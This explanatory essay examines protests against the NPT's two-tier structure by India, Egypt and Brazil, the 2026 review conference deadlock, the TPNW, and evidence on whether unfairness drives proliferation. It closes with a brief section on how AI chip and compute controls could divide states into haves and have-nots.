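An early draft at the 2026 review conference contained stronger wording on legally binding negative assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that don't have them. The fourth revision removed or weakened this wording, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the members did not adopt that version either.

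## What have states done in protest at the NPT's inequality?

States without nuclear weapons have objected to the NPT's two classes since before the treaty opened for signature, and some have gone further. India refused to join and built nuclear weapons. Egypt joined but stays out of the chemical and biological bans. Brazil accepts the inspections that the NPT requires but declines the extra ones. Members can also refuse to agree at review conferences. Just over half the world's countries have signed or joined a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. Governments gave public reasons for these decisions, but scholars disagree about how far those reasons explain them.

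### India stays out and tests

India exploded three nuclear devices underground on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. It had tested only once before, in 1974. India belonged to neither the NPT nor the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, so its 1998 tests broke neither. Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May.

That autumn Jaswant Singh, who advised the Indian prime minister on defence and foreign affairs, defended the tests in *Foreign Affairs*. In his article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), "apartheid" meant a difference in security as well as in legal status. Singh described a club stretching from Vancouver to Vladivostok, in which four nuclear powers protected their partners. By his count, American weapons also covered Latin America, Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and China had weapons of its own, which left only Africa and southern Asia without nuclear protection.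 By this measure Germany is privileged, even though the NPT puts it in the lower of its two classes of member.

Singh asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five permanent members of the Security Council safer, and why deterrence wouldn't work in India if it worked in the West. He would accept either a world without nuclear weapons or equal security for all countries. India had spent decades asking for a world without nuclear weapons. It called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954, a non-discriminatory treaty on proliferation in 1965, a treaty against using nuclear weapons in 1978, a freeze in 1982 and a phased plan to eliminate them in 1988. The nuclear powers turned down most of these proposals.

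Singh blamed two recent treaty decisions for ending India's restraint. He argued that the permanent extension of the NPT in 1995 had legitimised five states' nuclear weapons for ever. He wrote that India could have lived with an untested nuclear option as long as the world had not formally accepted such weapons. Many NPT members would dispute his reading of the extension. The first draft at the 2026 review conference included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply keeping the weapons indefinitely, according to the United Nations, but the final draft omitted it.

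The other decision concerned the test ban, which cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including India, ratify it. Singh called this requirement coercive and found it especially galling that China had insisted on it. The requirement exposed India to pressure from every government that wanted the treaty in force, but it could not make India sign, and India still hasn't.

Much of the article is about China and Pakistan. Singh accused China of supplying Pakistan with nuclear technology and missile parts while the United States ignored it. He wrote that India was the only country "sandwiched between two nuclear weapons powers", and said it had carried out the tests for security, not for domestic political reasons. He treated the unfairness and the danger as the same problem, because the rules let China keep its weapons, failed to stop it from helping Pakistan, and gave India no protection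 from either.

After the tests, India announced a voluntary moratorium on further testing. It offered to agree with any country that neither would use nuclear weapons first, and to join talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. Singh also declared that India was now a nuclear-weapon state, which he considered a fact and not a status for others to grant. The NPT's members have never accepted this claim, because the treaty's definition does make it a status for others to grant.

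Singh's article presents India as a loyal supporter of equal bans. He pointed out that India was an original party to both the chemical and the biological conventions, in keeping with its commitment to non-discriminatory disarmament. He wanted governments to pursue a nuclear weapons convention just as vigorously. The CWC's deadline for declarations required India to disclose its chemical arsenal about a year before it tested its nuclear weapons. India then destroyed the chemical weapons under inspection, and its diplomats still praise the CWC as non-discriminatory.

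### Egypt holds back from the equal bans

Egypt did the reverse of India. It joined the NPT in 1981 as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even though Israel stayed out, but it has never signed the CWC and has not ratified the BWC, which it signed in 1972. Egyptian governments have explained this in much the same way for decades, saying they will not accept new limits on other weapons of mass destruction while Israel remains outside the NPT with nuclear facilities that the IAEA cannot fully inspect.

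Egypt objects mainly to Israel's absence from the NPT, whereas Singh objected to the treaty's terms, which would have put India in the lower class if it had joined. Israel would have to join as a non-nuclear-weapon state and give up its nuclear weapons. That would meet Egypt's complaint without changing the treaty, because the two neighbours would be equal even if the five nuclear-weapon states kept their arsenals.

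In 1990, Egypt's President Hosni Mubarak proposed a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, widening an earlier plan that covered only nuclear weapons. Egypt says it is willing to give up all three kinds of weapon provided Israel does the same, and it treats the chemical and biological conventions as parts of that exchange. It can therefore describe its absence from the CWC as consistent with support for disarmament.

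Egypt has pressed the same demand inside the NPT. The 2010 review conference went further than the 1995 resolution on the Middle East by calling for a regional meeting on the zone, to be held in 2012. The organisers postponed the meeting. In protest, the Egyptian delegation walked out of an NPT preparatory session in Geneva in April 2013, but Egypt did not leave the treaty.

Israel too is outside both conventions, so each country can cite the other's absence as a reason for its own. Staying out limits which chemicals Egypt can buy, because the CWC forbids members to sell certain chemicals to states outside it.

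### Brazil declines the Additional Protocol

Brazil, which joined the NPT late and reluctantly, complies with the treaty but will not accept broader inspections than the treaty requires. Unlike most other non-nuclear members, it has not accepted an Additional Protocol, the voluntary agreement that widens the IAEA's access.

Brazil (2026) argued to the review conference's committee on non-proliferation on 5 May that Additional Protocols are "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and that nobody may make them a condition for using rights under the treaty. It said that its constitution rules out nuclear weapons and that its nuclear material is already inspected by both the IAEA and ABACC, an agency that Brazil and Argentina set up 35 years ago to check each other. The IAEA has consistently found that Brazil diverted no declared material.

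The delegation is right about the law, and it could cite the final document of the 2010 review conference as well as IAEA resolutions. But the IAEA's finding covers only material that Brazil has declared, and an Additional Protocol mainly helps inspectors look for what a government has not declared.

The delegation also argued more broadly that non-proliferation "cannot be meaningfully pursued in isolation" from the five nuclear-weapon states' duty to disarm. Treating the two separately, it said, would recreate the insecurity that the NPT was supposed to end. Brazil cited disarmament as part of its case against new obligations, but it did not promise in this statement to accept a protocol if those states disarmed.

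Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine makes the question more pressing. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear engines, even in warships. Inspectors cannot have unrestricted access to a military submarine, so a country that builds one needs a special arrangement for the fuel. Brazil has been discussing such procedures with the IAEA and ABACC since 2022. Brazil says the submarine will carry conventional weapons and run on low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs without further enrichment.

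Four days before that statement, on 1 May, Brazil said the problem was that the nuclear-weapon states had failed to carry out their promises, not that they had made too few (Brazil 2026). It wanted the five states to give regular, comparable reports on their arsenals, doctrines, modernisation and stocks of nuclear material. It also said that "the indefinite possession of nuclear weapons by a few" could not remain the organising principle of international security.

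Brazil was asking the five nuclear-weapon states only for reports, which are much less intrusive than the compulsory inspections that Brazil already accepts and they do not. This weakens any objection that Brazil was asking others for openness while refusing more of it at home.

### Review conferences that end without agreement

Review conferences adopt final documents by consensus, so any single member can block one. This gives states without nuclear weapons a way to protest from inside the treaty. However, Flatoff and Kimball recount that the decisive disputes at the last three conferences were about particular countries and regions.

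| Conference | The dispute that decided it | Who would not agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A proposed conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction | The United States |
| 2022 | References to Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine | Russia |
| 2026 | A sentence on Iran's nuclear programme | Iran rejected it and the United States insisted on it; the president put no text to a decision |

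In both 2015 and 2022, the state that blocked consensus was one of the five nuclear-weapon states. The 2015 dispute did concern inequality, because the proposed zone was aimed at Israel's arsenal, but the complaint about inequality was in the draft that the nuclear-weapon state blocked. The consensus rule protects the nuclear-weapon states at least as well as it helps the other members protest.

#### The Iran sentence

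The 2026 quarrel began on the first day, when the United States led a long objection to the Non-Aligned Movement's nomination of Iran as one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial job. Over the next four weeks the American delegation insisted that the final document mention Iran's failure to comply with its safeguards agreement. Many other governments, including Western ones, also wanted to express concern about that failure.

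Iran answered that the United States and Israel had bombed nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. An earlier draft condemned the attacks, but later drafts did not. At the closing session, Iran's delegate said that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country. He accused the United States, Britain, France and the allies under American nuclear protection of openly violating their own obligations by refusing to eliminate their arsenals. The American delegate called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator" and said it had taken the other members hostage.

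By the last day, 22 May, only one paragraph was still in dispute. It was mostly about compliance in general, but ended by stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Article II already forbids Iran, like Brazil and Japan, to make or acquire nuclear weapons while it is a member. The paragraph singled out Iran and added "never", although the treaty allows any member to withdraw.

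The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, could have put the draft to the members and made the objectors refuse in public. He decided not to, saying he wanted to stay neutral. "No one blocked consensus," he told reporters, explaining that he had seen there was none and had not put the text forward. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy 2026), an eyewitness account of the day, reports that either Iran or the United States would have had to object, depending on the wording. Viet's decision meant that neither had to do so publicly.

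#### Would the members otherwise have agreed?

The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft, which suggests that only Iran stood in the way. Elbahtimy is less sure and thinks several other unresolved differences could have wrecked the compromise. Chatham House says the Iran dispute was the main cause but suspects that something else might have made the conference fail.

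The draft had lost much of its support by then. Viet had issued a new version at midnight, with the conference due to end that day. To reduce disputes, he had removed a paragraph on nuclear sharing, in which a nuclear power bases its weapons in allied countries, and on promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons. He had also cut references to North Korea's nuclear programme and to the IAEA's safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. Flatoff and Kimball attribute the last two cuts to apparent Russian objections, and report that Japan, South Korea and some European governments were very unhappy.

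The states that complain about inequality had lost the most. Besides the principle about indefinite possession, the final draft had dropped criticism of the five for modernising and expanding their arsenals, and any mention of promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Elbahtimy reports that many delegates from non-nuclear states blamed heavy lobbying by the nuclear-armed ones, and found widespread indifference about the draft even among the NPT's traditional supporters. Ireland complained afterwards on behalf of the New Agenda Coalition, which also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The coalition had expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States", since many states without the weapons had shown a good deal of it.

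The draft would have answered a long-standing demand that the nuclear-weapon states report on their own conduct and discuss the reports with the other members. Earlier versions required this in every five-year cycle. The midnight version required it only in the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary", which probably meant excluding campaigners and international organisations. The United States proposed adopting the section on the review process separately, and Japan agreed. Russia and China objected to separating one section from the package, and Chatham House lists Iran with them as having blocked the proposal.

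So the members did not adopt even the weakened reporting rule. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, told the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their non-proliferation promises if the five ignored disarmament. The members will hold the next review conference in 2031, after preparatory meetings that start in 2028.

### An equal ban on nuclear weapons

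Some governments stopped waiting for the nuclear-weapon states and wrote their own treaty banning nuclear weapons. UNODA traces the effort to the NPT's 2010 review conference, whose final document expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria then hosted three conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people and the environment. In 2016 the UN General Assembly decided to hold negotiations on a ban.

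The negotiators met in New York in two sessions between March and July 2017. On 7 July they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The Netherlands, a NATO member, voted against. The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, ninety days after the fiftieth state had ratified it.

Any nuclear-weapon state could have blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament or at an NPT review conference. The 2017 conference could adopt it by vote, so the nuclear-armed states could block it only by persuading others to stay away.

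#### What the ban requires

Under the TPNW, no member may develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A new member has 30 days to declare whether it has nuclear weapons, used to have them, or has another country's weapons on its territory.

A state may join the TPNW while it still has nuclear weapons, but it must then eliminate them. The treaty text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, requires the state to report its progress at every meeting of the members until it has finished. The members must also designate an international authority to negotiate and verify the irreversible end of its weapons programme. The CWC put similar duties on possessors, but its negotiators wrote the inspection rules in advance and created an organisation to carry them out. The TPNW leaves much of this until a nuclear-armed state wants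 to join.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans possession, but this adds little for most of its members, since they had already promised in the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its bans on hosting another country's nuclear weapons and on helping anyone with prohibited activities add more. These matter most for American allies, which depend on American nuclear protection and in some cases have American bombs at their air bases.

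#### Who has joined

The treaty had 75 full members by the end of November 2026, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to Islands Business' *Nuclear ban treaty review opens amid rising global threats* (2026). Tonga was the most recent country to become a full member. The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty* listed 25 countries that had signed but not ratified when Tonga joined, so one more has signed since.

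None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the nuclear weapons ban treaty. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that they all stayed away from its first review conference, as did NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The report seems to be wrong about Australia, since the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki wrote in his newsletter that the deputy speaker of Australia's lower house would attend as an observer.

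Support for the TPNW varies widely by region. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 12 of Oceania's 16 states as full members. In Asia, 33 of 45 states are members, signatories or other supporters, but the opponents include China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, along with Japan and South Korea.

India opposed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) despite having complained about nuclear apartheid. In 1998 Singh called for negotiations on a convention to eliminate nuclear weapons, but he wanted them in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where the nuclear powers would take part and India would have a veto. When other states wrote a ban without the nuclear powers, India declined to join, saying that the Conference was still the right place. Brazil signed the treaty but had not ratified it by May 2024, according to *TPNW progress*,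 a page by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons.

#### The first review conference

TPNW members met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. South Africa, which had dismantled its own nuclear weapons, held the presidency. Its ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, said the idea that states could keep nuclear weapons for ever and never use them, by design or by accident, "defies credibility". António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in a video message that only total elimination could guarantee that nobody would use them again.

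Supporters of the TPNW therefore base their public case mainly on what nuclear weapons do, and less on who is allowed to have them. Singh argued that if the weapons were good enough for the five recognized nuclear powers, they were good enough for India, whereas Mabhongo's argument applies equally to Indian and American weapons.

The conference adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The NPT's members had failed to reach agreement in the same city in May. Agreement was easier at this conference because the states that rely on nuclear weapons had no vote. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and calls on all other countries to join the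 ban. The declaration also expresses alarm about the modernisation of nuclear arsenals and, in Kawasaki's account, about talk that makes the spread of nuclear weapons seem normal.

The conference's most practical decision was its agreement to set up an international mechanism for helping victims of nuclear tests and attacks. The TPNW obliges members to help victims under their jurisdiction and to clean up contaminated land. Much of this work falls on countries where others tested their bombs, because the governments that carried out the tests have not joined. The conference put off creating a trust fund, which members had been discussing since 2023, so they have yet to settle who will pay over the longer term.

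## Does unfairness itself weaken the NPT?

Critics of the NPT's inequality say that a double standard drives states to seek nuclear weapons. They also say it makes states less willing to help stop others from getting them, for instance by accepting wider inspections or backing sanctions. These claims are easy to confuse, but a government could withhold that help without wanting a bomb itself.

James Cartwright, a retired American general, and Thomas Pickering, a former ambassador, told Congress in July 2012 that they did not expect American and Russian nuclear cuts to persuade states seeking the bomb to stop. But they thought cuts could inspire other governments to "get tougher with recalcitrant states". Congresswoman Loretta Sanchez quoted them a week later at the House Armed Services Committee hearing *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2013). A bipartisan congressional commission had taken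 much the same view in 2009, in a passage that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprints.

### Does unfairness make states want the bomb?

The dates count against this claim. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, gave the committee a list of 29 countries that had at least explored building nuclear weapons. Twenty of them, including India, Israel and North Korea, began before the NPT opened for signature in 1968, so the treaty cannot have caused their decisions to start. Only nine began later, so interest in the bomb declined under the unequal treaty, although alliances and superpower pressure may have caused the decline.

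In *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, Scheinman (2021) finds that security best explains the known cases of nuclear proliferation. Pakistan and Israel had fought several wars with their neighbours, India wanted to counterbalance China, and North Korea presumably wanted protection from attack. Prestige and domestic politics also played a part, but Scheinman thinks slow disarmament does not explain any of these programmes.

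Statistical work points the same way. Kroenig (2016), *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. An earlier version, which Kroenig submitted to the House Armed Services Committee, treats each country in each year as one observation and estimates how much each factor changes a country's chance of starting a programme. Countries with a military rival and a strong industrial base were more likely to start one. The number of American warheads, which peaked at 31,255 in 1967, made no clear difference.

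In one of his extra tests, American allies were more likely to explore nuclear weapons while the United States was cutting its arsenal. This fits an argument that Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, made at the hearing. He thought countries such as Germany and Japan had stayed non-nuclear mainly because they trusted American nuclear protection, so deep cuts could produce more nuclear states. But the finding was one result among dozens of tests, and some such results will appear by chance.

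These studies measure disarmament rather than fairness. The NPT has had the same two classes of states since 1970, so researchers can't compare it with a period when it treated all states equally. Very few states have ever built a bomb, which also limits what statistics can detect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that researchers have not even settled whether the treaty itself slowed proliferation.

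In a 1958 estimate quoted in Ploughshares Fund's *The Impact of Nuclear Posture on Non-Proliferation*, American intelligence agencies predicted that a superpower test ban would restrain other countries' nuclear programmes. They thought the effect would fade unless the superpowers also made progress on reducing their stockpiles. The superpowers stopped testing later that year and did not resume until 1961, but France exploded its first bomb during the pause.

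Opinion in Iran shows that people can resent unequal treatment without wanting the bomb. Kori Schake, a researcher at the Hoover Institution, told the committee about a 2010 study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that 97% of Iranians considered uranium enrichment a national right but only 32% would support developing nuclear weapons. Iranians may not answer such questions frankly, but the gap is so wide that a government could become very popular by defending enrichment against foreign discrimination, whatever it privately intended to do with the uranium.

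### Does it make them less willing to help?

*Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, examines the "linkage" argument, which holds that progress on disarmament by the nuclear-weapon states increases other states' support for non-proliferation. Knopf tried to collect every argument on both sides and grouped the possible causes of this effect under five headings. The table gives an example for and against each.

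| Route | Why slow disarmament might matter | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Security | India's leaders cite China's nuclear weapons as a reason for their own | Many states mainly fear a neighbour that is not one of the five |
| Institutions | States can refuse new commitments until the nuclear powers offer something in return | A state gains from inspections of its neighbours whatever the five do |
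| Norms | If the five break their side of a bargain, others may feel less bound by it | States may think the spread of the bomb is wrong in itself |
| Domestic politics | Opponents of inspections can tell a parliament that the five have not kept their promises | A country's nuclear industry may oppose inspections anyway |
| Psychology | Unequal treatment can anger leaders enough to refuse a useful measure | Fear of a neighbour's bomb may be stronger than resentment |

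Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament would tend to increase support for non-proliferation. *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, his 2013 policy brief for International Security, calls the likely effect "modest" because so many other things influence governments. He considers fairness the strongest reason to expect a link. States without nuclear weapons say they face demands for new concessions, such as the Additional Protocol, before the nuclear powers have honoured the original bargain.

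Part of his reasoning is weak. He argues that some linkage probably exists because the case against it does not hold for every state, but this shows only that linkage is possible. His word "modest" also reflects his judgement of competing arguments rather than a measurement.

Scheinman finds no sign that progress or setbacks in arms control changed states' behaviour on proliferation, but he does see states withholding support as leverage. For years they have blocked proposals to make the Additional Protocol a legal standard, to discourage states from abusing the withdrawal clause, and to limit the spread of enrichment technology. Tannenwald reports the same pattern in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), and considers the evidence strong that states refuse such measures because they seem unfair, not because they would fail.

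Most governments have accepted the main extra burden, the Additional Protocol, even though the five nuclear-weapon states have done little to disarm for over a decade. Unfairness seems to have kept the protocol voluntary without stopping most states from accepting it. That is a real weakness, because the states inspectors would most like to visit can still refuse the protocol.

### What did past cuts buy?

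Christopher Ford, who defended the narrow reading of Article VI for the American government, is the best-known critic of the linkage argument, which he calls the "credibility thesis". Ford (2009) argues in *Nuclear Disarmament, Nonproliferation, and the “Credibility Thesis”* that the thesis assumes the nuclear powers lack credibility on disarmament, and that gaining it would win them much broader help against proliferation. He doubts both assumptions.

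A year later, Ford (2010), in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, pointed out that the superpowers' arsenals had been shrinking for two decades while proliferation grew worse. President Obama had promised to seek a world without nuclear weapons, but Ford thought this promise had achieved little. The Security Council did impose new sanctions on Iran in 2010, but he attributed them to Iran's own actions, such as secretly building an enrichment plant near Qom. He also doubted that talk of abolition had won over Russia and China, which showed no interest in it.

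Rademaker argued that if some governments hold back because the United States disarms too slowly, somebody should be able to name one, and he could not. He thought the most likely candidates were non-aligned countries such as Brazil, Egypt and South Africa. But no member of the Council had voted against the first three rounds of sanctions, and Brazil voted against the 2010 round after more than a year of American disarmament initiatives.

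Kroenig also examined 375 votes by 75 countries on 25 Security Council resolutions about proliferation. A larger American arsenal did not make other members less likely to vote yes. This is useful evidence, but diplomats negotiate resolutions before the vote and often drop those that would fail. If resentment had weakened a draft or kept it from a vote, his data would not show it.

Knopf replies that critics are wrong to focus on the number of warheads, because states without nuclear weapons care more about whether the nuclear powers intend to keep some for ever. A country can scrap thousands of obsolete bombs while spending heavily on replacements meant to last for decades. Knopf thinks that completing the thirteen steps promised in 2000 would signal that the nuclear powers intend to disarm eventually, and that American ratification of the test ban would be an especially strong sign.

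Ford had heard a version of this argument from two diplomats, Sergio Duarte of Brazil and Abdul Minty of South Africa, who told him that the cuts had brought no cooperation because the nuclear powers had not made them for the right reasons. He calls such arguments unfalsifiable because, until the last warhead is gone, somebody can always blame a lack of cooperation on insufficient disarmament. This is a fair criticism of anyone who names the missing step only after the previous one has failed. It works less well against Knopf, who named ratification of the test ban in advance. The United States has still not ratified the ban, so his claim remains untested.

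Obama's first years in office were a partial test. In testimony for the same hearing, Scott Sagan relied on research by Harald Müller, a scholar on the German delegation to the 2010 review conference. Müller found that only Iran and Cuba criticised Obama's nuclear initiatives in their speeches there. When Iran tried to prolong the committees' work, which could have wrecked the conference, Egypt's delegation chief overruled it within the Non-Aligned Movement. The final document encouraged all members to adopt an Additional Protocol, whereas the previous conference, in 2005, had produced no agreement.

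Sagan also treated Indonesia's move towards ratifying the test ban, completed in 2012, as direct evidence that Obama's policy had worked. This is a reasonable answer to Rademaker, because it names a country and something the country did. But the test ban is itself partly a disarmament measure, and Indonesia had no plans to test. A state accepting tougher inspections or costly sanctions in return would be stronger evidence.

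Ford was not impressed by the 2010 document either. He thought its passages on non-proliferation added little to those of 2000, and it did not mention the dispute over Iran. Sagan himself acknowledged that Egypt gave its agreement in return for the promised conference on a Middle East zone. On this evidence, American disarmament policy improved the atmosphere and helped members agree on a text, but it is much harder to show that it changed what governments did afterwards.

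### Refusing a deal that would help you

Economists use the "ultimatum game" to study why people refuse offers that would benefit them, as a state does when it turns down inspections that would make it safer. One player proposes how to divide ten dollars, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept two dollars. In experiments, many people refuse when offered a fifth of the money or less.

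Suppose a nuclear power proposes compulsory Additional Protocols for all non-nuclear states. The proposal is worth 8 units to the nuclear power and 2 to a particular non-nuclear state, after subtracting the trouble of hosting inspectors. The state is better off accepting. But suppose it dislikes unequal deals, and subtracts from its own gain a fraction *a* of the gap between the two gains. Accepting is then worth 2 − 6*a*. If *a* is more than one third, this is negative and the state refuses.

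If the nuclear power adds a disarmament step that reduces its own gain by 2 units and raises the other state's by 2, the gains become 6 and 4, and accepting is worth 4 − 2*a* to the other state. A state with *a* at one half would refuse the first deal, which it values at −1, and accept the second, which it values at 3. This is a simple version of the linkage argument, in which the disarmament step has to narrow the gap enough but does not have to make the deal equal. A state with *a* close to zero would accept both deals, so the disarmament step would not change its decision.

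The experiments show that people can care enough about fairness to give up money for it. They also lend some support to Knopf's point about intentions, because players tend to refuse a low offer less often when a computer or a lottery chose it. People seem to resent the person who made the offer as well as the amount.

These experiments reveal much less about governments. A player in a laboratory usually decides alone, about a small sum, and never meets the other player again. A foreign minister answers to a cabinet and a parliament, and losing the deal could leave the country with a nuclear-armed neighbour. Ministers also negotiate with the same countries for decades, so a state that cared nothing for fairness might still refuse 2 units today because it expected an offer of 4 next year. Tannenwald's evidence that states object to unfair burdens is therefore also consistent with hard bargaining.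 Governments also disagree about what each side has given up under the NPT, so there is no agreed equal split as there is with ten dollars.

### India, Egypt and Brazil

India's nuclear weapons programme began before India objected to the NPT. Kroenig dates its pursuit of the bomb to 1964, the year of China's first nuclear test, and its acquisition of one to 1987. So neither the treaty nor its permanent extension can have started the programme. Rivalry with China, and later Pakistan, explains it much better.

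The tests of May 1998 need a separate explanation, because India already had the means to make a bomb and had waited. One explanation is party politics. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party that had campaigned for nuclear weapons, took office that March and tested within two months. But a government led by the rival Congress party had prepared a test in 1995 and dropped the plan after American satellites detected it, so the BJP was not alone in wanting to test. The NPT was permanently extended that same year, which fits Jaswant Singh's complaint about the extension. But countries were also negotiating a test ban at the time, which gave any state that might want to test a reason to hurry, whether or not it felt wronged.

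India's later conduct suggests that it cared more about its own place in the system than about equality for everyone. In 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to nuclear trade with India even though India was outside the treaty, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, made an exception to its rules for India alone. Tannenwald notes that Indian leaders saw this as correcting an old injustice. After Pakistan asked for the same exception and was refused, it called India's exception discriminatory and blocked talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. Pakistan also had a military motive, because it feared that India would build a larger stock of this material.

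Egypt fits the bargaining explanation best. According to Kroenig's list, Egypt explored nuclear weapons from 1955 to 1980, and Israel has had a bomb since 1967. Egypt therefore stopped exploring nuclear weapons and joined the NPT in 1981 even though its neighbour was armed. Since then its cooperation has depended on what it was offered over Israel, from its help at the 2010 conference to its walkout in 2013. The United States and Russia were carrying out New START by 2013, so a lack of cuts by the superpowers does not explain the change.

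Egypt's ambassador, Hisham Badr, said that countries in the region felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". This could be hard bargaining or a real grievance, and may well be both. But Egypt's complaint is about a specific promise and a specific neighbour, so further American or Russian cuts would not resolve it.

The rival explanation for Brazil's refusal of an Additional Protocol is that it wants to protect its technology. Brazil enriches uranium in centrifuges it developed itself, and in 2004 it hid them from IAEA inspectors behind panels, citing industrial secrets. Tannenwald mentions the exposure of commercial information as a general drawback of inspections. Protecting secrets cannot be Brazil's whole reason, because the protocol's standard text lets a government restrict inspectors' access for that purpose.

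Brazil's other choices also fit an interest in its own enrichment. It opposed the demand that Iran suspend enrichment, which might have set a precedent. In 2011, it and the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that buyers of enrichment technology should have an Additional Protocol. Until a buyer has one, the guidelines also accept a "regional accounting and control arrangement" approved by the IAEA, which fits the agency Brazil shares with Argentina. Sagan counts Brazil's support for the guidelines as growing cooperation. The guidelines did tighten the rules, but Brazil gave up very little by supporting them.

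Brazil's diplomats have nevertheless been consistent about fairness. In 2013 one told an NPT meeting that members should avoid increasing the "imbalance between the rights and obligations" of the treaty's two classes of members. Brazil would oppose the Additional Protocol whether it was acting on this principle or only wanted to keep inspectors away from its centrifuges, so we can't tell from its refusal alone which motive matters more.

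### How to tell a grievance from a pretext

In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Ford (2011) argues that the complaint about unfairness deserves less respect because preventing nuclear war matters far more than fairness. He considers an unequal arrangement good if it prevents nuclear war. He also thinks critics contradict themselves when they call nuclear weapons useless yet object that only a few states have them. But these positions are compatible, because a government can believe that everyone would be safer without nuclear weapons and still see an advantage in being the only one with them. Ford accepts that complaints of unfairness will affect diplomacy anyway, whether they come from "genuine resentment" or "cynical rationalization".

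Tannenwald answers that the complaints cannot all be excuses for building bombs, because many come from states that are not trying to build any. She is right, but those states may have other motives to excuse, such as avoiding the cost of inspections, keeping a profitable customer, or getting something in exchange for their votes.

Private records are one way to check whether governments mean their complaints about discrimination. Ministers who complain in cabinet as well as in public probably do. Historians can already compare what West Germany and Japan said publicly about disarmament in the 1960s with what they were asking of Washington, but most of the papers on recent decisions are still secret.

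Governments could also test whether complaints about unfairness are sincere by making specific offers. Brazil, for example, might promise to bring an Additional Protocol into force within a year of American ratification of the test ban. A government using fairness as an excuse would avoid such a promise, because it might have to keep it. The nuclear powers could make the first offer, which would answer Ford's complaint that the demands keep changing. A kept promise would not fully show whether a government had a real grievance or was only bargaining, since it would keep its side of the deal in either case. But it would show that the complaint was not a pretext, which matters more to anyone trying to strengthen the treaty.

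Testing whether unfairness itself matters would require changing who bears a burden without changing how heavy it is. Suppose the five nuclear-weapon states accepted compulsory inspections of all their civil nuclear plants, under the same protocol that they ask Brazil to sign. Signing would still expose Brazil's centrifuges as much as it would now. If Brazil then signed, it had probably objected to the inequality, and if it still refused, secrecy or cost would be the likelier reason.

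The chemical weapons ban comes close to this experiment. Brazil and India both let international inspectors into their chemical plants under rules that also apply to the United States and China, as one would expect if equal treatment mattered to them. However, both countries have less to hide and less to lose in their chemical industries than in their nuclear ones, so the two cases differ in how burdensome inspections are as well as in how fair they are.

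## Which AI agreements would divide states into haves and have-nots?

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build. US export rules rank countries by how freely they can buy the best American AI chips. Researchers have drafted international agreements, some of which privilege a group of countries while others set the same limit for all. As with the weapons treaties, the test is whether two countries' rights or duties would change if they swapped places.

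Most of these rules and drafts regulate computing power. A company trains a leading AI model on thousands of specialised chips and stores the result as "weights", the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without repeating the training. A government that wants to hold other states back can therefore restrict the chips, the data centres that rent them out, the weights or the training itself.

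### Who has the computing power?

Only a few countries can make advanced AI chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. At the time, Taiwan's TSMC made 90% of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could build the machines needed to print them.

The data centres are concentrated too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers the group could identify, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and construction since then may have changed the shares. A lead in computing power also tends to grow, because a country with plenty of chips can run more experiments and learn how to build better models with the chips it has.

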